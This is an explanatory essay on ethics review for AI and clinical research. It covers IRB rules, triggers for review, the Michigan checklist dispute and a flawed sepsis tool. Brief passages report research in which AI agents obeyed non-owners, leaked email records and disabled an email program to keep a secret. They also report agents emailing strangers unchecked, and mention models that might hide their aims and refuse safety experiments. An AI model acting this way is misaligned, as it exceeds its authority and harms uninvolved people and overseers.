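# Ethics review for AI deployment and frontier model research

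## What ethics review is and why much AI work escapes it

In ethics review, people who are not running a research project examine it and decide whether it may go ahead and on what conditions. For research on people, an ethics committee does this. Americans call the committee an institutional review board (IRB), and most other countries call it a research ethics committee (REC). It reads the study's written plan, called the protocol, before the study begins. This prospective review has been routine in American medical research for about half a century.

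Ethics review grew out of scandals in medicine. In 1947, after hearing what Nazi doctors did to prisoners, the judges at Nuremberg set out ten principles for permissible experiments. The World Medical Association followed with its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, and its 1975 revision gave independent committees the job of judging risk. In the US, after a forty-year government study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, a national commission published the 1979 Belmont Report, whose principles still underlie American review. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British report on ethics review of AI research, points out that all of these codes assume a researcher and a subject who deal with each other directly. Much AI work involves no such relationship. A developer may train a model on the writing of millions of strangers, or release a system whose misuse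 injures someone who never used it.

### How a committee works

Most of the American rules on ethics review are in one regulation, the Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects, or Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) shares with other federal agencies. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a review committee must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one with no tie to the institution. The committee can approve a protocol, require changes or reject it. It can later suspend a study that breaks the committee's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. Much of the committee's independence comes from a limit on the institution's managers, who may stop a study the committee has approved but may not approve one it has rejected.

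The committee's main job is to weigh a study's risks against its benefits. It must find that the researchers have kept risks to participants as low as sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. It checks how the researchers choose participants, so that a study does not rely on prisoners or poor people because they are easy to recruit. It also reviews privacy and consent.

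To get consent, researchers must tell each person the study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks, and that they may leave without penalty. A committee can waive all this on five conditions. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. It must be impracticable to do the study without the waiver and, if it uses identifiable data, without the identifiers. The waiver must not damage participants' rights or welfare, and where appropriate the researchers must inform people afterwards. A large online experiment could plausibly meet all five conditions, so people may not know they are in a study even when a committee has approved it.

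The amount of scrutiny depends on the risk. Exempt studies need no ordinary committee review, though some need a limited check on privacy. Typical examples are anonymous surveys and brief, harmless experiments, such as an online game, with adults who have agreed to take part. Expedited review covers minimal-risk studies of the kinds on an official list. The chair or one experienced member can approve these alone, but rejecting a study requires full review, in which a majority of the committee meets and votes. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that many committees elsewhere sort applications with a checklist and send studies that involve children or deceive participants to the full committee.

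Continuing review is the repeated examination of a study while it runs. The Common Rule requires it at least once a year for studies that need full review, and researchers must get approval for protocol changes before making them. Since its 2018 revision, the rule no longer requires yearly review by default for expedited studies or for studies with only data analysis left.

### What the Common Rule covers

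The Common Rule applies mainly to publicly funded research. It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, once that agency has adopted the rule. Agencies adopt it separately, and AmeriCorps (2024), the federal agency for national service and volunteering, brought its own research under the rule only in November 2024. Many universities apply the rule, or something close to it, to all research by their staff. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. A technology company that funds its own study of how people respond to a chatbot usually falls under none of these rules, though it may choose to convene a review committee.

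Two definitions determine whether a committee reviews work that the rule covers. One is of research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that tests a feature purely to improve its own service can therefore say that it is not doing research, though the distinction is harder to draw than it looks. The rule also explicitly excludes some activities from the definition, including authorised operations in support of intelligence or defence.

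The other definition is of a human subject, the rule's term for a human participant. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator either gathers information by intervening or interacting with the person, or uses "identifiable private information". Some AI work falls outside this definition because the information it uses is not private or not identifiable. Information is private only if the person could reasonably expect it to go unobserved or unpublished, so a post on an open forum would normally not qualify. It is identifiable only if the investigator can readily tell whose it is. Even when information is both, studies that reuse it are exempt if it has become publicly available.

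The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) gives the example of researchers who use mammograms that hospitals already hold to train a model to spot breast cancer, then compare its answers with the diagnoses doctors made at the time. The researchers don't interact with any patients, and once the names are removed, the study may legally have no human participants, however many women's scans it uses.

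Removing names also protects people less than it used to. An outsider can sometimes identify people in an anonymised dataset by combining it with others, and WHO considers voice samples and genomic data impossible to de-identify. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that research on non-identifiable private information remains outside the Common Rule and that advances in AI have reopened the question of whether the rule protects people well enough. The rule's drafters anticipated some of this. They required agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to list techniques that turn anonymous data into identifiable data. However, a stricter reading of the word would not address public data. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a project that inferred people's sexual orientation from their faces. It passed ethics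 review because work using images from the internet did not count as research on human subjects.

Other countries draw the line differently. According to WHO, the Indian Council of Medical Research requires review for secondary use of health data, while British projects that use social media or geolocation data need no ethics approval. Crowd workers paid per task to label training data or rate a model's answers are a borderline case nearly everywhere. WHO and the Ada Lovelace Institute both found it unclear whether these workers count as human participants, although many work for poor pay in exploitative conditions.

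The American exemptions may also grow. *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, from an activist newsletter (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), reports that HHS plans changes that would let more studies bypass ethics committees.

### Harm to people outside the study

If a committee had fully reviewed the face-analysis project, it would have asked about the people in the photographs. The people with the most to lose were others whom an employer or a police force might one day scan, but the Common Rule excludes them from the committee's review. Under the rule, a committee should not treat "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility (45 CFR 46.111(a)(2)).

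The same clause allows the committee to count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour, so the committee weighs the good that the findings might do in the world but leaves out much of the harm. HHS's text does mention outsiders elsewhere, in the duty to report unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others". That duty begins only after something has gone wrong, and it gives a committee no ground for refusing a protocol.

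There is a decent case for the clause. A handful of volunteers has no special skill at forecasting how society will use a finding, and if they could block research for its imagined consequences, they could easily end up blocking unpopular topics. This disagreement came up in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions, where some participants objected that research institutions should not decide which research is appropriate based on its possible social effects. The institute wants committees to require researchers to submit a statement of those effects, but it left open whether committees should reject a proposal over a bad statement.

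The case is weaker when the effects arrive soon. According to WHO, AI research can become a commercial product in as little as 12 months after its release, while a typical drug takes a decade or more. When the gap is that short, the people who will use the product or be harmed by it are nearly as foreseeable as the research participants.

All of these gaps apply to a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A company trains it with private money, largely on public text, and its most serious risks, such as help with a cyberattack, fall on people who were not research participants. Extending the Common Rule to private research would not fix this, because the review committee would find few or no human participants in the protocol and would have no mandate to weigh the risk of an attack.

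### Why committees struggle with the AI work they do see

WHO argues in its July 2026 report that the way ethics committees operate does not suit AI research, even where they have authority over it. The report covers only health research and leaves out drug discovery, so its findings do not automatically apply to chatbots or frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute reached much the same view of AI research in general four years earlier. Its evidence was limited to the workshops and eight interviews, but the agreement is some reason to think that the problem extends beyond medicine.

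WHO's main criticism is that committees judge AI research at the planning stage, when its risks often surface later, such as when a model turns out to be biased or a team finds a new use for an old dataset. Continuing review is meant to address this, but WHO finds that committees often neglect it for lack of resources. The Common Rule also drops the requirement for continuing review once a study reaches the data-analysis stage, when an AI team may well be coming up with new questions to put to the data. WHO also describes a tool for predicting sepsis that an American health-records company built and tested on its own patient records. Independent researchers later found, in work that the company disputes, that the tool missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for nearly one in five of all hospitalised patients. A committee could hardly have predicted those figures from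 the plan, but someone checking early results from the hospitals might have caught the problem.

Committees are also decentralised. Each usually belongs to one institution, so a project that spans several countries can receive contradictory decisions. A study that runs through a social media platform may have no partner institution in the countries where its participants live, which leaves no obvious committee there to review it. The Common Rule now generally requires a single committee to review the US part of a study across several American institutions, which reduces duplication within the US but doesn't affect review in other countries.

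Private companies may never submit their work for ethics review because, according to WHO, they are not used to doing so, want to protect their intellectual property, or do work that does not qualify as research on humans. Some use in-house committees or pay outside ones, a few of which are run for profit. Even when a company partners with a university, it can run the study alone and choose not to submit it. But company review is not always weaker than academic review. Some of the corporate committees that the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed considered effects on society, which academic committees seldom do, and one reviewed projects at several stages, though none of them had a member from outside the company.

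WHO is wary of sending every AI study to ethics committees, because members are often unpaid, few have training in AI, and the number of studies could overwhelm them. Researchers already complain that committees are slow and bureaucratic. WHO does not prescribe which AI studies committees should review, and it looks to others to share the work, including funders, journals, regulators and the data access committees that decide who may use a dataset.

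### Where else review can happen

An ethics committee has most of its power at the start of a project. Somebody could also stop or change an AI project at other points, the earliest of which is funding. A funder can ask applicants to describe the risks to society and withhold the money until they have addressed them, whether or not the project has human participants. Funders don't have this power over a company that finances its own work.

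Such a company's main decision is whether to launch a model or feature, which it makes through an internal process called launch review. The decision is usually the company's alone, but for some products, especially medical ones, a regulator must also agree.

Journals and conferences can reject a paper or require its authors to discuss possible harms. But the work is already done by then, and the authors can still post it as a preprint without peer review. Much of what companies build is never written up as a paper, so journals and conferences don't review it.

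People outside the company can see what a system does in ordinary use only after its release. The developer can still change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model it has published for download.

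## Deciding which AI projects need review

The designers of an ethics review have to choose its triggers, the features of a project that make review compulsory. If there are too few, a dangerous project can start before anyone outside the team has read the plan, but too many can delay low-risk work for weeks, such as a student's project to sort photographs of birds. Triggers determine only whether a project is reviewed, so the review's thoroughness can still vary with the risk.

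### Human participants

Most universities decide whether a project needs ethics review mainly by whether it has human participants. This test is easy to apply, but contact with people is a poor guide to danger. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) studied AI companions in two parts. An ethics committee approved the part in which participants described their relationships with their companions. The other part analysed public source code, so it did not count as research on human subjects. Yet the paper warns that designers could misuse its account of how companions work to make users more attached, and this warning mainly concerns the code. *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026), on AI agents that improve themselves, reports that the project needed no ethics approval because it had no human participants. That is a fair reading of the usual rules, though many people would want someone to review work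 on self-improving software.

This trigger is hardest to apply to crowdworkers. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) cites a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers at the top language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020, of which only 14 mentioned ethics approval or an exemption. Universities disagree about whether such studies need review. Whittier College's policy suggests that interviews about things or products may not count as human subjects research, while Loyola University's covers any published study in which researchers interact with people.

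The dispute is over the word "about" in the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. A worker who marks the nouns in a sentence supplies information about the sentence, not about themselves. In another study, researchers paid some workers 15 cents per question and offered others a further 15 cents for each question that fooled a model, then compared the results. The comparison produced information about the workers, so they are human subjects.

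Kaushik and colleagues defend this distinction by comparing hired workers with researchers. Researchers on small projects often label the data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves, so the same task can't turn a hired worker into a participant. If it did, every member of every research team would be a participant, since they all supply information that the research uses. This seems right as a reading of the definition, but the employment and workplace-safety laws that Kaushik and colleagues would rely on to protect workers may not cover a freelancer paid by the task.

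The definition also has a loophole. One team can collect data from crowdworkers and publish it with anonymous worker codes, and another team can then use the dataset to study the workers. In one real case, the second team trained models to predict which worker had written a text. It is possible that neither team needs review, although a single team that did both would. Kaushik and colleagues would close this loophole by adding "releases" to the definition, so that it covers collecting such data for publication. A team could still split its work into two protocols and publish nothing in between, so they also want committees to judge related studies together. This requires researchers to know their questions in advance, which AI researchers often don't.

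Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its harmful outputs, are also hard to classify as staff or research subjects. In one study, crowdworkers provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train a safer one. The workers look like staff, but the team also sorted the offensive language into types, and someone could use the data to learn which workers were good at abuse. The work may also harm them psychologically. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on this, so it drew on evidence about content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment and exercises for stepping out of role after a session. A committee could require the exercises but can't provide secure jobs, so workplace rules seem better suited to protecting red-teamers.

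### People exposed without taking part

A second possible reason to review a project is its effect on people who never joined it. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* reports that writers disagree about whether committees should look beyond the research subjects whom American rules protect. Those in favour argue that researchers have a duty not to harm anyone, so committees should consider outsiders whenever they can identify and prevent the risk to them. The problem predates AI agents, as when a participant in *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* worried that a study's location tracker could create legal trouble for undocumented people travelling with the wearer.

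AI agents make it easy for a project to affect people who have no part in it. The AI Village, a project that gives AI agents computers and real email accounts, told its agents in December 2025 to do random acts of kindness. According to the AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they sent hundreds of thank-you emails to strangers. The programmer Guido van Rossum replied "Stop." In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed one email from the project's logs and showed that an agent had found the address in a public code record. Willison objected that the recipients had nothing to do with the experiment and that no person had checked the messages.

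Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, answered that agents need real-world access for anyone to learn how well they handle real tasks. Binksmith thought the wasted time was minimal but conceded that the team should have acted sooner, and the project barred unsolicited email. The harm was small, but an ethics committee might never have seen the plan, because the organisers were studying the agents and the strangers were not obviously participants. Asking whether the system would contact, record or act on people who had not agreed would have caught the plan, but it would also delay harmless work, such as a delivery robot whose camera films a pavement.

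### What the system is for and what it can do

Sensitive uses are a familiar reason to require review, since committees already give more attention to studies of patients or children. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives committees a decision tree to determine which American regulations apply to a clinical AI study, with separate guidance for each stage of development. China's rules use a list of high-risk activities. Persuasion also belongs on such a list. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of comments that undisclosed AI accounts posted on a Reddit forum, argues that rules built on individual consent can miss harm to a whole community. But a list of uses doesn't cover general-purpose models, which have no particular use when developers train them.

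Autonomy is harder to use as a trigger for review. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked agents to act on behalf of people who were not their owners. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records. In another case, an agent that couldn't delete emails disabled its whole email program to keep a secret. These are good reasons to review agents before they handle real correspondence. But much ordinary AI research now involves agents that write and run code, and a rule covering all of them would delay a lot of routine work. It makes more sense to limit the trigger to agents that can act outside a sealed test environment without a person's approval.

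Foreseeable misuse is the trigger for review that comes closest to what worries people about frontier models. Biologists have categories of dual-use research to identify this risk, but AI has no settled equivalent, and almost any software can help a criminal a little. The trigger also covers defensive work, because researchers sometimes attack a system, or build a malicious one, to make another more robust, and a written description of this work looks much like a description of the misuse it is meant to prevent.

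Capability thresholds, which some AI companies use in their safety policies, are tied more directly to the danger. Their weakness as a trigger for prospective review is that nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists.

### The amount of computing

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before starting. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Gold and Purves (2026) object in *Pushing the Limits* that a model just under the line is no safer than one just over it. That is true of every numerical limit, including speed limits. A more serious problem is that compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is.

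A rough calculation shows how loosely a compute limit tracks risk. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the limit of 10^25. Training a finished model of 70 billion parameters on another 100 million tokens of virology takes about 4 × 10^19, less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the limit. Even if the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the total stays below the limit.

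Gold and Purves have a different reason to care about computing, which is its environmental cost. They searched for the ethics policies of 24 research-intensive British universities and found 22, of which 13 mentioned the environment. Such policies typically don't specify how much harm brings a project into review. Gold and Purves would send a project to the committee if the answer to any of four questions is yes:

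- Does it need specialist hardware, such as graphics processors (GPUs)?
- Does it use cloud computing, for scale or convenience?
- Do its algorithms need more computing or storage than typical desktop software?
- Does it use services that rely on any of these, such as large language models?

The reviewer would then check seven things, including whether a simpler method would work and how much carbon the project is expected to emit. The argument for the trigger is that the damage is slow and happens in distant data centres, so neither the researcher nor the committee is likely to notice it unprompted.

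This is far too broad to trigger review by itself, though. A historian who has a chatbot summarise some letters would answer yes to the last question, and a project using one GPU counts the same as one using a hundred thousand. Emissions grow with electricity use, so a numerical threshold suits this harm better than most, although Gold and Purves avoid numbers because a fixed line is arbitrary. They accept that only practice will show whether their thresholds are right, and they have yet to pilot them. Asking whether a computation is necessary also creates a legal problem, because it comes close to judging research quality, which England's university regulator wants ethics review to avoid. It would take less work to start with an energy estimate on the application form and review only projects above a set amount.

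### Experiments on AI systems for their own sake

Some philosophers want ethics review for experiments that might harm the AI itself. John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel proposed this in *Here’s why AI deserves the same rights as animals* (The Next Web, 2019), using animal care committees as their model. Those committees check that scientists don't kill vertebrates needlessly or make them suffer unduly. Basl and Schwitzgebel expected an AI committee to approve all AI research being done at the time, but they wanted it ready in advance because protections for human and animal subjects came only after serious abuses. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats committees for human and animal research as partial models.

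Researchers now run experiments that an ethics committee would want to review, and they set their own rules during the work. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) subjected a model to harsh criticism. The researchers found no established standard for how much was tolerable, so they ran pilot tests to choose a level. *The Pain Axis* (2026) manipulated how models represent pain. Its researchers committed to using the weakest intervention that gave a measurable response where possible, and they decided against debriefing the models because that could expose new copies to the same harmful material.

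AI systems that design experiments differ just as much. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked five models to build potentially distressing experiments on other models. When the task was impossible by design, Claude Opus 4.8 included an exit option for the subject in 29% of cases without being asked, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude also wrote a debriefing message in 15% of cases. A review committee could at least make the use of such safeguards consistent.

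In *Does Claude Need Review Board Protection?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Gary Comstock argues against protecting Claude for now. Comstock grants that Claude has four of the five capacities of simple animal minds, including concepts and causal reasoning, but thinks it lacks sentience. On this view, pain regulates a living body that can be injured, and a system with no body has nothing for pain to be about. Comstock calls this a hunch, so it can hardly settle the matter, but it does show how little evidence a committee would have.

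Wolfson (2026) argues in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* that tests which might reveal consciousness could hurt a conscious system, and that researchers can't get the system's meaningful consent without already knowing whether it is conscious. Wolfson proposes grading protection by behaviour. A system with no signs of inner experience would be treated as equipment, and one that shows distress or expresses preferences would get more care. But language models learn from human writing and can express distress and preferences on request, so nearly any chatbot might qualify for the extra care.

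Compulsory review would also be a heavy burden on safety research, which often has to deceive models to see how they behave. The forum post *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* points out that a model with hidden aims might refuse the experiments most useful for safety. It suggests a refusal budget of, say, 1% of experiments, but says nobody knows whether this would work. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, favour voluntary principles, which seems about right at present. Researchers can use the mildest stimulus that works and avoid needless repeats with little effort and without a committee.

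### How Oxford rethought its scope

The University of Oxford faced many of these questions at once. In 2023 its central research ethics committee, which sets policy for the subcommittees that review applications, began to examine whether its procedures suited AI research. In March 2024 the committee held a half-day workshop for researchers and committee members. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, who took part, describe the workshop in *Ethics Review of AI research* (2025).

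Workshop participants broadly agreed that AI does not need its own system of ethics review. Some warned against applying strict scrutiny to a project just because it involves AI. A new diagnostic tool may deserve full committee review, for example, but a model that helps turn findings into art probably doesn't. The university therefore needed criteria for distinguishing high-risk from low-risk AI research, and the workshop's first recommendation was to develop them. The other six recommendations included training for committee members, a specialist advisory panel, a register of AI studies, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change as they run.

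Oxford is setting up the panel and the register, and is monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. Kerasidou and colleagues report no results yet. Workshop participants struggled with energy use and effects on society. Nobody could say how a committee should compare the electricity used by a cancer project with that used by an art project. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders or data access committees may be better placed to judge these issues.

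### Five projects, seven triggers

Five invented projects show how the triggers differ in practice:

- A student uses one GPU to train an image classifier on public photographs of birds.
- A company gives half the users of its companion chatbot, some of them teenagers, a version that remembers past conversations, and compares how often people come back.
- An academic team trains a 70-billion-parameter model further on virology papers, to see how well it can answer hazardous biology questions.
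- A laboratory tells an agent to organise a local event and lets it email strangers unchecked, to see how well it plans.
- A company trains a general-purpose model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

| Trigger | Bird classifier | Chatbot memory test | Biology fine-tune | Emailing agent | Large training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | No | Yes, if it counts as research | No | Unclear | No |
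| People exposed without taking part | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Sensitive use | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compute above 10^25 operations | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Acts without approval | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Foreseeable misuse | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Environmental cost (Gold and Purves's questions) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot test exposes outsiders because users tell the companion about their friends and partners, and this version stores what they say. The entry for the large run in the same row is unclear because it depends on whether the people who wrote the training text count as exposed.

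Four of the five projects deserve review from outside the team, but the human-participant trigger clearly catches only the chatbot test, and even then the company can say it is just improving its product. Only the misuse and environmental triggers would catch the biology project before the team built the model. A capability threshold might catch it afterward. The environmental questions would put all five projects on hold, including the bird project, so they don't help in choosing which ones to review.

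Exposure and misuse together flag all four projects for review and exempt the student's. Their weakness is that the team normally answers the misuse question about its own work. A compute limit flags nothing more in this set, but it is harder to dispute, so it is a useful backstop for large models. It would not help with a small project that changes its subject. If the student switched from birds to human faces and tried to infer sexual orientation, only the misuse question, or a list of sensitive uses that included face analysis, would then flag the project.

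## Telling research from quality improvement

Hospitals, like companies that test features on their users, often say they are doing quality improvement rather than research. Quality improvement means work to improve one organisation's own service. American regulators have had to decide where quality improvement ends and research begins, and hospitals can now introduce AI tools under the same label.

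Most competent hospital projects meet the first part of the Common Rule's definition of research because they are systematic investigations. Disputes are usually about the second part, whether the team designed the project to contribute to generalizable knowledge. In *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds and conducts medical research, takes "generalizable" to mean applying beyond the institutions that run the project.

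HHS does not count it as research when, for example, hospitals adopt a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors and then check their records to see whether errors fell. But if a hospital tries an untested treatment, both to improve care and to establish scientifically how well it works, the project may be research as well as quality improvement. Even then, an exemption or another limit in the Common Rule may mean the project doesn't need committee review.

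### Why publication, randomisation and risk don't settle it

The definition depends on what a team intends, which outsiders can't see, so it is tempting to look for something more visible.

According to HHS, the intent to publish isn't enough to make a project research. People publish accounts of work that isn't research, and some research is never published. *Association of Infectious Disease Physician Approval of Peripherally Inserted Central Catheter* used data from 42 Michigan hospitals, but the University of Michigan's committee classed the project as "not regulated" because its purpose was to measure and improve existing practice. Many journals still refuse original data from projects without committee approval, according to *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, so a team that hopes to publish has a reason to apply for approval even when the law doesn't require it.

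Randomisation is a better sign of research, since people rarely assign treatments by lottery unless they want to compare them. NIH treats any project that randomises as research. *Sustaining Improvements in CLABSI Reduction in a Pediatric Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, which describes a project that its committee did not consider human subjects research, specifically notes that patients were not randomised. But a clinic could randomise two reminder letters just to choose one for its own patients, and plenty of research has no randomisation. Treating all randomised projects as research also creates a bad incentive. A hospital can avoid review if it switches on a tool for every patient because other hospitals already use it. Switching the tool on for a random half would expose fewer people and teach the hospital more, but the hospital would have to apply for review.

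The Common Rule uses risk mainly to decide how closely a committee should look at research. An anonymous survey can therefore count as research even if a dangerous reorganisation of a ward counts as quality improvement. NIH, however, counts a project as research if its evaluation changes care in a way that adds risk. Added risk is a sensible reason to examine a project, but it isn't part of the Common Rule's definition of research.

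### The Michigan checklist

The best-known dispute over the boundary began in 2003, when Peter Pronovost, a critical-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, planned a safety programme with Michigan's hospital association. The programme included a five-step checklist to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in intensive care. The checklist reminded doctors, for example, to wash their hands and put on a sterile gown and gloves. The Hopkins ethics committee exempted the project from review as a study of existing data.

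Pronovost and colleagues reported the results in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (2006). Across the 103 intensive care units that supplied data, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no control group, so it couldn't prove that the programme caused the fall. *Explaining Matching Michigan* concludes from later controlled studies, including a randomised trial elsewhere, that the effect was probably real.

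*Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* recounts that, soon after the study was published, someone complained anonymously to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees ethics committees. Hopkins replied that its part was exempt research and that the Michigan hospitals had only been doing quality improvement. In July, OHRP (2007) rejected both claims. The exemption for existing data could not apply, because the data did not exist when the committee received the application. The application set out hypotheses and described the project as involving human subjects, and the published paper called the programme a "study intervention". OHRP concluded that the project was research conducted without proper review, and that Hopkins had failed to ensure informed consent from the patients and staff.

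In November OHRP (2007) noted that Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project until a committee approved it, and that the university was auditing its other quality improvement work. The surgeon Atul Gawande (2007) then wrote in the New York Times, in *A Lifesaving Checklist*, that the agency's aim is to protect people, but "lately you have to wonder". An extract in beSpacific's *Lifesaving Hospital Program to Combat Infections Discontinued by HHS* credits the programme with saving more than 1,500 lives, but overstates what happened when it says that OHRP shut the programme down. The letters describe a halt to data collection and surveys and do not forbid doctors to follow the checklist.

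In February OHRP (2008) let the work continue without committee approval. The checklist had become standard practice in the Michigan hospitals, which were now using it solely to care for patients and sending Hopkins only de-identified data. OHRP still classed the first phase as research. Although many people saw the decision as a reversal, The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, observed that officials had not significantly changed their position. OHRP also said the first phase would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent, so following the rules might not have been very hard.

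Pronovost next wanted to take the checklist to other states. OHRP's *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) says that the main question for each hospital is whether it is introducing the programme for a research purpose, or whether anyone has "altered or controlled" it to answer a research question. The new hospitals only wanted to reduce infections, so their use of the checklist was not research. Hopkins's study of the results was research, but it needed no committee review because the infection figures were aggregated and the staff surveys were anonymous. Patients in the new states would get the same checklist as patients in Michigan, with much the same risks, but the law treated the two cases differently because the hospitals had different reasons for using it.

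### Should one standard cover both?

*An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass, Pronovost and colleagues, 2013) argues that oversight should not depend on the distinction between research and quality improvement. It puts clinical trials, quality improvement and similar work into a single category of "learning activities", which use health information or deliver care with the aim of learning how to improve care.

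Seven obligations would apply to all of these activities. Hospitals and researchers must respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgment, give each patient the best care, avoid imposing non-clinical burdens, and address health inequalities. Professionals and institutions must keep learning from their work, and patients have a duty to contribute to that learning. According to *Ethics for a learning health*, a set of slides on the framework, the more an activity compromises any of the first four, the more oversight and patient authorisation it needs. A study of how often to repeat a routine laboratory test could go ahead without asking each patient, because few patients have strong values at stake in the answer.

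Their most practical argument is that hospitals have a reason to design projects that don't look like research, even if they learn less from them, because research brings heavy oversight and ordinary practice brings little. In *Call to revamp ethical framework on human research*, Faden says of the two kinds of work that "if you scratch the labels off them, they look exactly the same". Ordinary practice also isn't safe enough to serve as the unregulated baseline. The framework cites evidence that adult patients in the US get only about half of the treatments doctors recommend for them.

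One reply is that the existing rules are flexible enough. When OHRP closed the Michigan case, it quoted its acting director, Ivor Pritchard, as saying that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity" (OHRP 2008). On this view, Hopkins needed a quick review by one committee member, and no new system of ethics was necessary.

A deeper reply is that purpose matters morally. A doctor treating a patient is supposed to consider only that patient's interests. Someone running a study also wants a reliable answer, which can mean keeping a patient on an assigned treatment that the doctor would otherwise change. When work is labeled research, outsiders know to look for this conflict, and it could be easier to overlook if patients had a duty to contribute.

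For AI, Faden and colleagues seem to have the better account of where the danger lies, since a hospital with no research purpose can still install a bad model. But applying their standard would mean reviewing every change a hospital makes, and ethics committees are already short of time. Keeping the legal definition and adding a separate check for quality improvement would take less work. Canada has some experience with this. Glavinovic, Hingwala and Harris (2022), in *Quality Improvement in Canadian Nephrology*, describe ethics review designed for quality improvement and a screening tool for telling it from research.

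### How hospitals classify AI tools

Recent American guidance applies the existing categories of research and quality improvement to AI. The first step in the MRCT Center's 2025 framework is to decide whether a project is research. Local improvement usually isn't, unless the team wants to apply the lessons more broadly. NIH's 2026 guidance, which is not specific to AI, is more detailed. A project is probably quality improvement if it aims to improve NIH's own care or processes immediately, uses an intervention already established elsewhere, and will adapt as it goes. It is research if it involves any of randomisation, added risk from the evaluation, an intervention beyond current science, or a non-standard practice. NIH wrote this for its own staff and the MRCT Center's framework is voluntary, so other hospitals may classify projects differently.

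If a hospital buys a familiar AI scribe to reduce paperwork by listening to consultations and drafting the doctor's notes, that would normally count as quality improvement. A new triage tool that decides which emergency patients wait longest would be research under NIH's questions because it is a non-standard practice. Prediction models are harder to classify. A team that builds one and wants to show that the method works is doing research, but a hospital that buys the same model two years later can argue that this is quality improvement because others already use it.

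The weak point is the word "established", which could mean only that a product has sold well. HHS's examples are stricter, covering procedures that are "known" to reduce errors or "widely accepted". The ambiguity matters because adoption is fast. WHO describes a health-records company that had 60 clinical uses of AI in development in early 2024, and whose partner's AI scribe had drafted more than 150,000 notes in a year. WHO questions whether such tools had enough testing and oversight before they were introduced. Even when a company asks a committee about its own tests, the committee may decide that product improvement is outside its remit.

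Makridis, Boese and colleagues added questions about AI to committee applications at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (2023), they report that reviews became faster and reviewers found AI projects easier to assess, but they say quality improvement projects still need something similar.

### The sepsis model

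WHO describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters. The records company that made the tool released it rapidly to hospitals that already used its software, before anyone independent had tested it. In later outside tests, which are disputed, the tool missed two thirds of cases and flagged nearly a fifth of all patients.

At those rates, if 60 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would catch about 20 of them and raise alerts for nearly 200 people, so roughly nine in ten alerts would be false. WHO reports that staff developed alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention. By then, many American health systems were using the model to guide decisions about millions of patients. The company eventually released a version with different data variables, a new definition of when sepsis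 begins, and advice on tuning the model to each hospital.

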